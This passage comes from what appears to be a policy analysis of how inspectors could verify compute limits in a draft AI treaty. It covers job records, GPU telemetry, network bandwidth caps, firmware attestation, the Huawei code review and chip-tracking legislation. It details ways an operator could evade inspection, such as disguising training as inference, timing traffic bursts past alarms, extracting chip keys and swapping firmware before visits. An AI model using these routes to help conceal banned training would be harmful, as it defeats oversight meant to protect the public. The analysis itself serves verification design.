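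When the researchers withheld one type of disguise at a time, the classifier still caught an average of 92% of the disguised training, but only 43% to 87% for the hardest disguises. Training that ran across several chips was easier to recognize, partly because the chips have to exchange results in characteristic patterns, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it. The telemetry of a job on 1,000 chips might be even more distinctive, but the largest of these tests used eight.

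If the example facility ran only inference for a month, a 3.1% error rate might lead the classifier to label enough of that time as training to account for about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, three times the post-training limit. Job records would help because an inspector could judge each job on thousands of windows instead of one. If the errors were scattered at random, almost every job would then get the right label. But errors may well cluster in particular kinds of work, and the classifier might mislabel an unusual inference job all month.

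More detailed counters exist, but reading them slows programs down. Rahman and Tajdari's WAVE system can distinguish kinds of inference with 87 to 93% accuracy, but the tool it relies on makes programs take at least 13 times as long, which is too slow for continuous monitoring. Other research looks for measurements that would remain useful even if the chip's own counters weren't trusted. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) found that changes in timing and memory delays can reveal how heavily a chip is in use, which could help check that a chip recorded as idle really was idle.

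### Reinforcement learning in the records

These methods are weakest for reinforcement learning, which is a repeated cycle of writing attempts, scoring them and updating the model. Only the update looks like ordinary training.

The share of time spent writing answers varies widely. Gholipour and Assuncao timed the first 60 steps of a run on a 32-billion-parameter model and found that writing took 49% of the time, or 58% when they lengthened the model's reasoning. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a model learning to code and 91% for one learning mathematics, with answers of up to 16,000 tokens. With limits of 32,000 tokens or more, the share passed 95%. In an example from *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a single step took about 413 seconds, including 300 for writing answers, 85 for judging them and 10 for updating the model.

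If an inspector classified that last run in 30-second windows, each step would span about 14 windows, of which at most two would contain any part of the update. A perfectly accurate classifier would label the rest as inference, so the inspector might conclude that the job was mostly inference with some training mixed in, even though all of it served to train a model.

None of the training runs that Rahman and Tajdari describe was ordinary reinforcement learning. The closest were training runs disguised by mixing in up to 20 times as much inference. A classifier trained only on undisguised work caught 52 to 60% of these. It caught 87 to 100% when it was also trained on other disguises, and all of them when its training included examples of the same kind. This suggests that a classifier could learn to recognize reinforcement learning from enough recordings of it, preferably with windows long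 enough to cover a whole step. Testing this would be one of the most useful next experiments.

Reinforcement learning also distorts the estimate of FLOP. Chips run well below their peak speed while generating answers, and *History Rhymes* found that some also sit idle until the longest answer in a batch is complete. If the sample job were a reinforcement learning run that spent 90% of its time generating answers at 5% of peak speed and 10% on updates at 40%, its average utilization would be 8.5%. The estimate would then fall from 3.4 × 10^23 to about 7 × 10^22 FLOP. The same job record could therefore fit a run that used more than three times the post-training limit or one that stayed below it.

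Counting tokens works better. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides the total into three parts:

total FLOP = writing + updates + scoring

The compute used for writing depends on how many tokens the model wrote, and the compute used for updates depends on how many it learned from. These counts can differ because a developer may discard most of the attempts. At the ten FLOP per parameter per token of a baseline run, a model with 32 billion parameters would reach the post-training limit after about 310 billion tokens. If the developer wrote and scored every attempt but learned from only a quarter of them, the model would reach the limit after writing about 570 billion tokens. An inspector would need both token counts from the developer's logs, because neither Slurm nor chip telemetry records them.

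Some operators may also split the work into separate jobs, with one group of chips writing attempts and another updating the model's parameters. The first group could then look like an ordinary service in both the job records and the telemetry. However, it needs a new copy of the parameters after every update, which is about 64 gigabytes for a model with 32 billion parameters in a 16-bit format. A commercial service has little reason to reload its model every few minutes, so regular bursts of incoming data might link the two groups. This idea still needs testing, and the bursts would be smaller if a developer sent only small changes to the parameters.

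### Deleted records and honest mistakes

Inspectors can examine records only for as long as the operator keeps them. Slurm lets operators set the age at which its database deletes job records, and SchedMD notes that Slurm doesn't archive them first unless the operator turns archiving on. Young (2024), in *Manually initiating a DB purge*, asked other Slurm users how to cut three years of job records to 12 months because the site had no need to track anything. A year of records is plenty for inspections every 90 days, but it would not help an inspectorate that received a tip about a training run from 14 months ago, so the treaty would need to set a minimum retention period.

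Operators may delete the most informative job records first. In *Plans to introduce purging parameters for the database job_script_table?*, a 2025 thread, a Slurm user called Ole asked whether operators would be able to delete stored job scripts separately. Someone replied that the scripts take up a lot of space and suggested deleting old records sooner. A 2026 version of Slurm added separate options for deleting scripts and environment settings, according to *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05*. Operators can now keep the basic job records for years while discarding the scripts that would help inspectors connect jobs to a model.

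Telemetry takes up far more space. Nine readings a second from each of 4,000 chips come to about 93 billion readings a month, so an operator would probably want to keep only averages after a few days or weeks. A five-minute average would show whether a chip was busy, but it would almost completely hide a ten-second update. If a treaty relied on telemetry to recognize reinforcement learning, it would have to specify how much detail operators must keep and for how long.

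Even a full set of records can mislead an inspector. SchedMD warns that some systems don't gather all the usage data and that Slurm then prints a zero, so a zero can mean either no activity or no measurement. Under one setting, Slurm also prints a zero for chips that a job did receive. Ordinary users normally see only their own jobs, so an inspector with an ordinary account could mistake a small part of the history for the whole. Some work may never enter the records, for example when an engineer logs in to a machine directly to test it.

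Mistakes like these matter more because the limits are low. At the example facility, seven hours of full operation are enough for a banned post-training run, so a fault that erased one night's job records could hide a violation. Honest facilities will have such faults too, so inspectors would need other evidence for those hours, such as power readings or telemetry from a separate system. Otherwise, they would have to treat every database failure as a possible breach of the treaty.

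## What cluster configurations show

A facility's cluster configuration, meaning how its chips are grouped and networked, shows what work it is set up to do, while job records list the work it has done. If the racks at the example facility can exchange data only very slowly, the operator can't easily use them together to train one large model, whatever it names the jobs. An inspector who knows that the racks stayed separated for the whole quarter can infer, without reading any job records, that the operator is unlikely to have trained such a model across them during that time.

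Configurations also help inspectors judge whether other evidence is complete. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that measurements of training cover everything only if the inspector knows which devices belonged to the cluster. The operator of the example facility could give inspectors accurate records for 50 racks but omit the other five, which were run by a second scheduler.

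### From network maps to access rights

An inspector would probably start with the network topology, a map of which chips connect to which switches and how fast each link is. Links within a rack are usually much faster than those between racks. Switch settings determine which machines are allowed to exchange traffic and at what rate.

The Slurm scheduler groups machines into named partitions, with rules about who may use them and how much one job may take. A partition that lets a single job hold 1,000 chips for a month suits training better than one that limits each job to eight chips. But an administrator can rewrite these rules in seconds, and they don't apply to programs started outside Slurm.

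Storage links are easy to overlook, but they let two racks with no direct connection pass a model back and forth if both can write to the same storage system. A limit on the network between chips therefore achieves little unless it also covers storage. Access rights determine who can run jobs, open stored models and change all the other settings, so an inspector would want to know how many people could lift a limit.

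### Chips that can serve a model but not train one

The main use of configurations in verification is to create inference-only facilities, where slow links between groups of chips leave enough capacity to serve users but too little to train a large model. When many groups train one model in the ordinary way, each group has its own copy and works on different text. After every step, the groups combine their gradients, numbers that indicate how to adjust each parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters has 70 billion gradients, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. A link of 25 gigabits per second carries about 3.1 gigabytes per second, so sending them takes about 45 seconds.

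Groups that serve users receive questions and return text, which takes kilobytes per second. They have no gradients to exchange. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured training and inference traffic between two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Ordinary training averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second, while text inference averaged around 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second, and video generation needed less because each clip took long to compute.

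| Limit on each group's link | Data per second | Time to send 140 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 400 Gbit/s | 50 gigabytes | 3 seconds |
| 25 Gbit/s | 3.1 gigabytes | 45 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | 125 megabytes | 19 minutes |
| 8 Mbit/s | 1 megabyte | 39 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 125 kilobytes | 13 days |

A limit of 25 Gbit/s would be too high for the MIRI draft. If the example facility trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 16 million tokens per step, it would need about 150,000 steps to reach 10^24 FLOP. At 45 seconds each, the exchanges would take about 77 days, so the run would be very inefficient but would still fit into the 90 days between updates of the chip register.

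Researchers have proposed much lower limits. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design for a system the company has not yet built, recommends 1 Gbit/s for each rack of 72 chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest 1 megabyte per second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* derives a limit of 1 Mbit/s for groups of 128 H100s, using figures from Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Each group would have to send 131 gigabytes of gradients per second to train at full speed, but would need only about 85 kilobytes per second to receive text for inference. Without compression, training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth.

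An operator could also try dividing the model's layers among the groups, so that each group passes on its intermediate results instead of gradients. The same report estimates that a limit of 1 Mbit/s would restrict this method to 12.5 tokens per second. It would still be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's original run even if the results were compressed a hundredfold.

Even a perfect limit leaves each group free to train by itself, so one large site becomes, in effect, 55 small ones. A rack of 72 recent chips counts as about 180 H100-equivalents. It could complete the smallest banned training run in about 65 days under the faster assumption of 8-bit arithmetic at 50% of peak. It could complete a banned post-training run in less than a week.

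A chip count could rule out a banned training run within 90 days only if each group stayed below about 130 H100-equivalents, or 52 recent chips. Ruling out banned post-training would require limiting groups to about five chips. Five such chips have a little under one terabyte of fast memory, far less than the roughly six terabytes that Lucid Computing estimates a leading model needs for its parameters alone. Bandwidth limits are therefore a plausible way to enforce the draft's ban on training but a poor way to enforce its limit on post-training.

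Lucid Computing's design is instead meant to hinder the training of a new model ten times larger than today's leading ones. Such a model would not fit in one rack during training, so its intermediate results would constantly have to cross the slow links between racks. A router that sends each request to a random rack would make it even harder to get those results to the right place. The company estimates that these restrictions would increase the chip-hours needed for training at least 350-fold. That estimate does not apply to a model with 70 billion parameters, which fits easily in a single rack.

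Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips would slow some reinforcement learning setups more than others. If one group generates attempts and another updates the model, sending each new copy of a 32-billion-parameter model between them would take about 18 hours at 1 megabyte per second. But an operator could keep both jobs inside one rack, or use a method such as LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters and so sends much less data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested neither workaround and warn that limits may not work against them.

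### A cable or a setting

An operator can limit communication between racks by unplugging the fast cables that connect them and leaving one slow link from each rack to the outside. Inspectors can see the empty sockets, seal them and point a camera at them. Reconnecting dozens of racks would take hours in front of that camera.

The operator could instead set the limit in a network device's configuration. The ports on one AMD network card can run at 25 to 400 Gbit/s, depending on how the owner configures them. A rack set to the lowest speed looks the same as one set to the highest. An administrator could raise the speed within minutes, possibly from another building, and lower it again before the next inspection.

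Inspectors should prefer to limit bandwidth through cabling where that is strict enough, but standard Ethernet cables usually carry at least 1 Gbit/s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore proposes a device with a physical switch that limits a link to either about 1 Mbit/s or about 400 Gbit/s. Cameras and occasional visits would show the switch's position. Lucid Computing suggests that two rival parties could each build a limiting device and install both on the same link, so that a backdoor in one device would not be enough to lift the limit.

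Operators need the fast position to load models. At 1 Mbit/s, loading the 405-billion-parameter model would take about 75 days. The device might allow fast transfers once every 48 hours, but an operator could misuse those periods to exchange updates. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest loading models from a server that inspectors trust. They also note that loading a model sends data in only one direction, so the outgoing link could presumably stay slow throughout.

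Even with physical limits on the network, inspectors would have to open machines at least once to look for undeclared network cards, and they would also have to check the management network. The racks might need enclosures that block radio signals, because a hidden radio link as fast as a 5G phone's connection might carry enough data for distributed training. Separating chips into groups smaller than a rack is harder with cabling alone, because the rack's internal switches connect all 72 chips.

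### How often inspectors would have to check

If a limit is only a setting, the inspectorate has to check it often. Suppose the operator of the example facility lifted the limit in short sessions spread across a quarter, adding up to the 28 hours that a banned training run needs. One unannounced check per day, at a random time, would have about a 69% chance of catching at least one session. A random check every hour would almost certainly catch one. No inspection team could do that at every large data center, so software would have to read the settings.

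Such a system needs an agreed starting configuration, a list of every network device, and a log of each change and who made it. Honest operators routinely replace failed switches and move machines, so inspectors would have to match these changes to repair records. Otherwise, they would soon ignore most of the alarms.

Inspectors also need a reason to believe the readings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a protocol in which the operator must attest that the monitor covers every link between machines and that nobody has altered its figures. Their prototype does not meet this standard because it runs on the operator's hardware, which they say makes it "trivially spoofable", and because it leaves out the management network. A more secure version would depend on the firmware of the cards and switches that report the settings.

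The prototype also shows why a hard limit is better than an alarm. Its monitor took a reading every 15 seconds, so an operator might time bursts of traffic to avoid the speed alarm. A second alarm, for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour, would eventually catch this. A device that physically can't carry more than 1 megabyte per second would prevent such bursts. Both methods deal only with the amount of traffic, unlike network taps, which copy its content for analysis.

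### Training methods that need less communication

The main objection to this is that developers are learning to train with much less communication. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for perhaps 100 or 500 steps before the groups combine their changes. Developers can also compress the changes before sending them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning that these advances make networking restrictions "increasingly questionable".

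*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that by late 2025, researchers had used such methods on models with up to 10 billion parameters and cut communication by a factor of up to 500. But it cautions that few studies had tested how well the resulting models performed on practical tasks after fine-tuning. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters that volunteers and paid contributors could help train over ordinary internet connections. This was the largest collaborative training run of its kind at the time. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google team reported results comparable to standard training, including after post-training.

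Google's motive was reliability, because one broken chip can halt thousands of others in ordinary training, while loosely connected groups of chips can keep training without it. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to improve these methods even if they never intend to train over the internet. The MIRI draft would restrict research that endangers verification, but much of this work is already public.

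*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) identifies a drawback to these savings, a loss of quality when groups that have drifted apart combine their changes. Further compression may still be possible. Reddy's *A Link Budget for Learning* (2026) found in simulations that updates might need only one to five bits per number instead of 16. The models were tiny or early in training, so the number of bits needed for a large model near the end of its run remains unknown.

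Rahman (2026) used a simulator in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and concluded that large training runs are feasible at ordinary internet speeds, at roughly three times the cost of using a single cluster. He also estimates that training *Covenant-72B* took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly half the MIRI draft treaty's threshold for a ban. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, decentralized projects are unlikely to gather as much computing power as the leading companies this decade. That is less reassuring for a treaty whose threshold is far below the scale of leading models and whose likely violators are states that already own the chips.

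One reply is to set lower limits. Most of the successful experiments used connections much faster than the strictest proposals would allow. For instance, *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) reports training a small model almost as fast over 300 Mbit/s links as over a 100 Gbit/s network. Rahman found that costs rise steeply when bandwidth falls well below ordinary internet speeds. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype, a basic version of DiLoCo cut total traffic about a hundredfold, but its bursts still reached 150 to 200 megabytes per second, far above the limit. They did not test a version that compressed its updates or spread them out.

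The limit of 1 Mbit/s already takes such methods into account. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumed that developers could exchange updates 100 times less often and make each one 100 times smaller. Even then, training would need about 13 megabytes per second, around 150 times what text inference needed in the paper's example.

But inference needs increasing bandwidth too. Lucid Computing estimates that a new rack reading text at full speed takes in about 1.8 megabytes per second, roughly 14 times what a 1 Mbit/s link can carry. With many images, the estimate rises to 30–60 megabytes per second, about the speed of a good home internet connection. An inspectorate could probably still set a workable limit for racks that handle only text. For racks that handle images, a limit that allows legitimate inference may also allow low-communication training of a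 model that fits in one rack.

The other reply is to combine the limits with more evidence. Rahman recommends chip registries, limits on the memory of unregistered clusters, and protection for whistleblowers. These measures matter most when an operator splits a training run across several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that data volumes and network addresses might expose such a run, but only if the companies hosting its parts share information.

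Configurations could reduce how many job records inspectors need inside a declared facility. The operator of the example facility might declare 50 racks as text-only, with slow links and groups small enough to rule out a banned training run, and keep five racks for research and images. The operator would then need to explain any sustained training in the 50 racks, and inspectors could focus mostly on the records of the other five. Those records would need to be nearly complete, because five connected racks could finish a banned training run in about 13 days.

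## What access to firmware means and what it adds

Inspectors receive both telemetry and bandwidth settings through firmware. When monitoring software requests a chip's utilization, a small firmware program stored on the chip reads the sensors and returns a number. Someone who altered that program could make it return 5% while the chip ran at full speed. Access to firmware therefore gives inspectors little information about what a facility has computed, but it helps them judge how far to trust the rest of the software evidence.

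### Where the firmware is

An AI server contains many small processors besides its main one, and most run their own firmware. Four kinds of device matter most to an inspector.

| Device | What its firmware controls | What altered firmware could do |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator (the AI chip) | Power, clock speeds, memory, activity counters | Understate how hard the chip is working |
| Management controller | Remote administration, hardware inventory, updates to other devices | Report false serial numbers or install other altered firmware |
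| Network card | Port speed, traffic counters | Exceed a speed limit or leave traffic out of the count |
| Switch | Which ports exchange traffic, and how fast | Connect racks that the configuration lists as separate |

The management controller is a small, easily overlooked computer that stays on even when the main machine is off. Administrators often use it to update the other devices.

The example facility has about 1,000 trays with four AI chips each. If each tray also has one management controller and four network cards, and the racks contain about 500 switch trays, then roughly 9,500 devices have firmware worth checking. Most devices of the same type would run identical firmware, so inspectors would have to understand perhaps a dozen programs and confirm thousands of copies.

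Telemetry can be falsified even if the firmware is sound. After a reading leaves the chip, it passes through a driver and a monitoring tool on the host machine, and the operator can change either one without touching the firmware. To rule out altered readings, the chip would have to sign each reading before sending it, or inspectors would have to check the host's software too.

### Four grades of access

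The lightest grade of access is reading version numbers. An inspector reads the firmware version on every device and compares it with the manufacturer's list. This finds machines with outdated releases and known flaws, as well as unexplained differences between neighboring racks. But the firmware reports its own version, so anyone who can alter it can make it report an approved one.

An inspector can check firmware by comparing its fingerprint with a list of approved ones. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string computed from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same one. The inspector can compute the fingerprint from a copy read directly out of the device's storage, or ask the device for a signed report of it. A match shows that the firmware is the same as the approved copy. It doesn't show what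 the firmware does, so for that the inspector depends on whoever approved the list.

Inspectors could review the source code, the human-readable text from which the maker builds the firmware, for problems such as a hidden instruction that understates utilization. They would also need evidence that the firmware in the machines was built from that code.

Control of the signing keys is the most powerful grade of firmware access because it allows someone to change the chip's behavior. The chip's maker signs each firmware release with a secret number called a private key, and the chip rejects any release without a valid signature. Whoever holds the key can therefore write new firmware that every chip of that type will accept. The new firmware might count training operations for an inspectorate, but it might also copy out a company's AI model or shut the chip down.

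### How a chip proves what it is running

Secure boot is the process by which a chip rejects unsigned firmware. It typically works as follows:

1. At the factory, the maker builds a small, unchangeable program into the chip, together with a way to recognize the maker's public key. A public key can check signatures but can't create them.
2. When the chip powers on, this program loads the first part of the firmware and checks its signature.
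3. If the signature is valid, the first part runs and checks the next part, and so on until everything has loaded.
4. If any signature is invalid, the chip refuses to run that code.

The signature check prevents the operator of the example facility from running its own firmware that makes busy chips look idle, but the maker could still sign such firmware for a favored customer. An operator might also install an old release that has a valid signature and a known flaw, unless the chip blocks old releases. And because the check happens at startup, it doesn't stop someone from later exploiting a flaw in the running firmware.

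Secure boot alone tells an outsider nothing. Attestation adds a report that an inspector can check from a distance:

1. As the chip starts, a protected part of it records the fingerprint of each piece of firmware.
2. The inspector sends the chip a random number, so that the operator can't reuse an old report.
3. The chip signs the random number and the fingerprints with a private key unique to that chip.
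4. The inspector uses the maker's certificate to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip, and then compares the fingerprints with the approved list.

The inspector no longer has to take the operator's word for what is installed, but does have to trust the maker. The maker designed the part that records fingerprints, usually supplies the list of approved fingerprints, and decides which keys to certify. A dishonest maker could certify a key held in an ordinary computer.

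The inspector must also assume that the operator has not extracted the chip's private key. With a copy of the key, an operator could sign reports describing approved firmware while the chip ran something else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies key extraction as the main security issue for chips that report their own location, and the same issue applies to firmware reports.

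Even with these weaknesses, attestation would make some simple frauds much harder. Replica servers like those in the alleged Supermicro-linked scheme could not answer the inspector's challenge unless they contained a genuine chip with a certified key. Inspectors would have to power up the stored machines to run this test, but that is a modest request compared with asking to read job records.

A chip's firmware report covers only the period since the chip last started. An operator could run different firmware overnight and restart with the approved version in the morning, so inspectors would need to send challenges at random times or have the chip include a count of its restarts in each report. The larger limitation is that the report doesn't show what work the chip did. A chip running only approved firmware can train a banned model, because the same firmware supports both legal and illegal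 training.

### Britain's review of Huawei's code

Britain has already tried to vet a foreign company's products by reading their source code. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010 to examine equipment that the Chinese technology company Huawei sold to British telecom operators. Huawei owned the center, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) decided which products were relevant and sponsored the staff's security clearances. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* describes a staff of 39, who all had to hold the clearance level used for the intelligence services. In 2019 they completed 42 evaluations of individual products and four of whole network deployments.

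Huawei gave them unusually deep access. In 2018, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board, Huawei's headquarters approved the center's new building to hold all of the company's source code. The center also had working equipment and copies of British operators' networks for testing.

The evaluators struggled to establish what the board calls binary equivalence, meaning that Huawei had built the software running in Britain from the source code they had reviewed. They first tried in 2011 and failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending them only part of the source code. In December 2016, Huawei promised the full code and its build tools, and it appears to have supplied the full code from 2017. By the end of 2018, the evaluators had matched one product to its source code and were working on four more. The board warned that until Huawei fixed its build process, nobody could be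 confident that the reviewed code was the code in use.

A year later, the evaluators had confirmed matches for eight product builds. But each match was still a special project for Britain rather than a routine result of how Huawei made software, so the NCSC doubted that the progress would last. There was also a lot to match, because the four British operators were using five versions of the same 5G base station, with very large patches between them.

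The HCSEC Oversight Board's published confidence declined as the evaluators learned more. Its *1st Annual Report*, covering 2014–15, concluded that the risks Huawei posed to critical networks had been "sufficiently mitigated", although the evaluators did not yet have the full source code and had not matched any of it to a shipped product. Its *2017 Annual Report* offered "only limited assurance", and the board was still using that phrase in 2020. An inspectorate should be wary of reassuring results from a source review if nobody has yet matched the code to the shipped product.

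The evaluators reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018 and significantly more in 2019, including some serious flaws in equipment that the public could reach. While fixing those flaws, Huawei added a command that could switch off other protections. The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. Such judgments about intent are hard to make from code, because a deliberate weakness can look exactly like a careless one and would be easy to hide among many careless ones.

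Britain then restricted Huawei's equipment for a different reason. In May 2020 the United States tightened its rules on foreign products made with American technology. Huawei had already begun replacing American components, and the evaluators expected the new designs to take more work to check. Their decade of knowledge was much less useful for hardware they had not studied. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), the NCSC feared that it could no longer provide enough assurance for some products. In July 2020 it advised operators to stop buying them, and the government announced that Huawei would be out of British 5G networks by 2027.

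An inspectorate would have some advantages over the British evaluators. The example facility might have one model of AI chip with one firmware release, far less to review than dozens of telecom products. If chip makers set up their tools so that the same source code always produced an identical file, inspectors could build the firmware themselves and compare fingerprints. But Britain had a cooperative vendor that wanted to keep selling there, and the network operators using the equipment were on Britain's side. A treaty inspector would have to assume that the operator might be cheating, and would have no comparable commercial leverage over the chip maker.

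Source review therefore seems worth having for a small, stable set of firmware, mainly to decide which fingerprints to approve. It is weak assurance on its own, because the Huawei center needed about eight years and a specialist staff to match source code to its first product, and every later update had to be matched again.

### The H20 dispute and the Chip Security Act

Chinese officials have raised similar concerns about American chips. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company sold in China. Fortune (2025) reported that officials demanded that Nvidia explain "backdoor safety risks", including whether someone could track the chips or turn them off remotely. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. The meeting came about two weeks after the US government allowed H20 sales to resume, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia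 over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

In a statement translated in heise's *"Sophisticated" backdoors*, the regulator cited a call by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. It also claimed that American AI experts had described tracking and remote shutdown technology for Nvidia chips as mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely, and the following week it denied that they contained kill switches (Sun, 2025, *Nvidia Denies Chinese Allegations of 'Kill Switches' in AI Chips*). The summons was a demand for information and not a finding of guilt, because a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law (Geopolitechs, *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*).

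Even if Nvidia's denial is true, the company controls the signing keys and could issue new firmware next month that does something the current release doesn't. A Chinese reviewer who had read every line of today's code would still worry about the next update.

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, the American bill behind part of this dispute, in May 2025 to stop smuggling. By early December 2026, it was close to becoming law. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report on December 3 that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had signaled support for the first time. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that this was the last approval needed to attach the Act and two related bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

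The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require, within a year of enactment, a way of checking that exported AI chips have not gone to forbidden destinations. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 allows a "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism" or a physical one, such as periodic site audits (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman argues for random audits, because audits described only as periodic could give owners time to move chips.

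Inspectors could locate a chip by timing its replies. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a chip's signed reply reaches a trusted server one millisecond after the server sent its request, the chip is at most about 100 kilometers away. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. This method again depends on the private key staying secret, because an operator could put a stolen key in a computer near the server and move the chip abroad.

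The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has said that Nvidia representatives told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, says that prototypes already work on H100 chips and could use the chips' existing attestation features. It also points out that the bill can't be read as requiring a kill switch.

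The Act would help a treaty inspectorate find chips, but not determine what those chips were computing. During a banned training run inside a declared facility, every chip would still be where it should be. The Act might also make Chinese officials more suspicious of firmware from American companies. Beijing has already denounced the decision to add the three measures to the defense bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

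### When a rival makes the chips

Whether a firmware report is convincing depends on who made the chip and who reads the report. The treaty's members would be states, but the company that writes the firmware may belong to the rival of the inspected state.

| Facility and chips | Main fear of the inspected state | Main fear of its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese facility, Nvidia chips | An update could spy on the chips or disable them | The operator has broken the chips' protections |
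| American facility, Nvidia chips | Foreign inspectors could learn about weaknesses in the chips | Nvidia has signed firmware that hides training |
| Chinese facility, Chinese chips | Foreign inspectors could learn about weaknesses in the chips | The maker has signed firmware that hides training |

American officials would probably find firmware evidence most persuasive at a Chinese facility full of Nvidia chips, but China would also have the most reason to resist it there. At an American facility with the same chips, China would have little reason to accept Nvidia's list of approved firmware. Export controls may make Chinese facilities with Nvidia chips less common. One bill accompanying the Chip Security Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. China would then presumably get more of its capacity from Chinese chipmakers, whose firmware signatures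 American officials would be reluctant to trust.

Chip makers also have obligations to their own governments. According to Faisal, Nvidia announced in late November 2026 that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track processors for US government audits. This suggests that a chip maker can impose monitoring on its customers without a treaty, but it also gives other states reason to question whose interests the monitoring serves.

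The treaty could require each member to make its own chip makers cooperate, but a state can't compel a company outside its jurisdiction. If China declared a facility with Nvidia chips, China could not hand over Nvidia's source code. The United States would have to order Nvidia to provide it, and Nvidia could reasonably object that the code is a trade secret and that disclosing it would help attackers.

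A shared signing system might solve part of this problem. The chips would accept new firmware only with signatures from the maker and from reviewers appointed by each side, so neither side could install a secret update alone. Baker and colleagues similarly recommend that, if monitoring features can also enforce rules, several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. However, shared signing would slow urgent security fixes, and either side could block an update for political reasons. It would probably also require new chips, because the unchangeable startup program in existing chips typically accepts the maker's signature alone.

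None of this would reveal a hidden circuit. To find one, Baker and colleagues propose scanning a chip's physical layout and checking it against the published design, which they list as an unsolved research problem. They also want the designs of the security features to be published, so that experts from rival states could examine them before anyone manufactured the chips.

### Monitoring built into the chips

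The most ambitious use of firmware is to have the chips keep records for inspectors. A chip could log traces of the programs it ran and sign the log. Software could then analyze the log without showing inspectors any private code or data. Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually leave smaller margins of error than any other, and that a full version could verify compliance by itself.

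Such a log could fill several gaps in ordinary job records. A chip can directly read the number format a program uses and could count the program's operations, so inspectors would no longer have to guess at utilization. The log could also record fingerprints of the model files that each job loaded and saved, which would connect successive jobs in one long training run. This precision would help greatly in enforcing the low limit on post-training.

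Some chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which keeps a program and its data encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using it to ensure that only code that both parties have approved can run, without revealing either party's secrets to the other. But it warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

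The notes on MIRI's treaty, published on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, also argue that current technology probably has vulnerabilities that chip owners could use to get around monitoring. According to the notes, verification would probably need either continuous on-site monitoring or chips that are switched off until the technology matures. With mature mechanisms, inspectors could monitor chips remotely with confidence.

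The low limits in the MIRI draft support this caution, since as few as 52 recent chips could complete a banned training run within 90 days, and about five could complete a banned post-training run. An operator with 4,000 chips would therefore need to defeat the monitoring on little more than 1% of them. It would have the chips in its own building, with as much time and equipment as a government chose to provide. If every chip had a different private key, the operator would have to extract each key separately. But a flaw in the startup program might expose every chip of that model at once, and the maker could not fix it with an update because nobody can change that program.

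Inspectors on site would make these attacks harder. Opening a chip to extract its key leaves physical traces, and the operator would have to remove the tray from a sealed rack to do it. Inspectors could also pull trays at random, read the firmware directly from storage, and compare fingerprints. If the operator had altered the 52 chips on 13 of the 1,000 trays, a sample of 100 trays would have about a 75% chance of including at least one altered tray, and a sample of 200 about 95%. If the operator had altered only two trays for a post-training run, the larger sample would have a 36% chance. A purely software attack might leave nothing to find if the operator restored the original firmware before the inspectors arrived.

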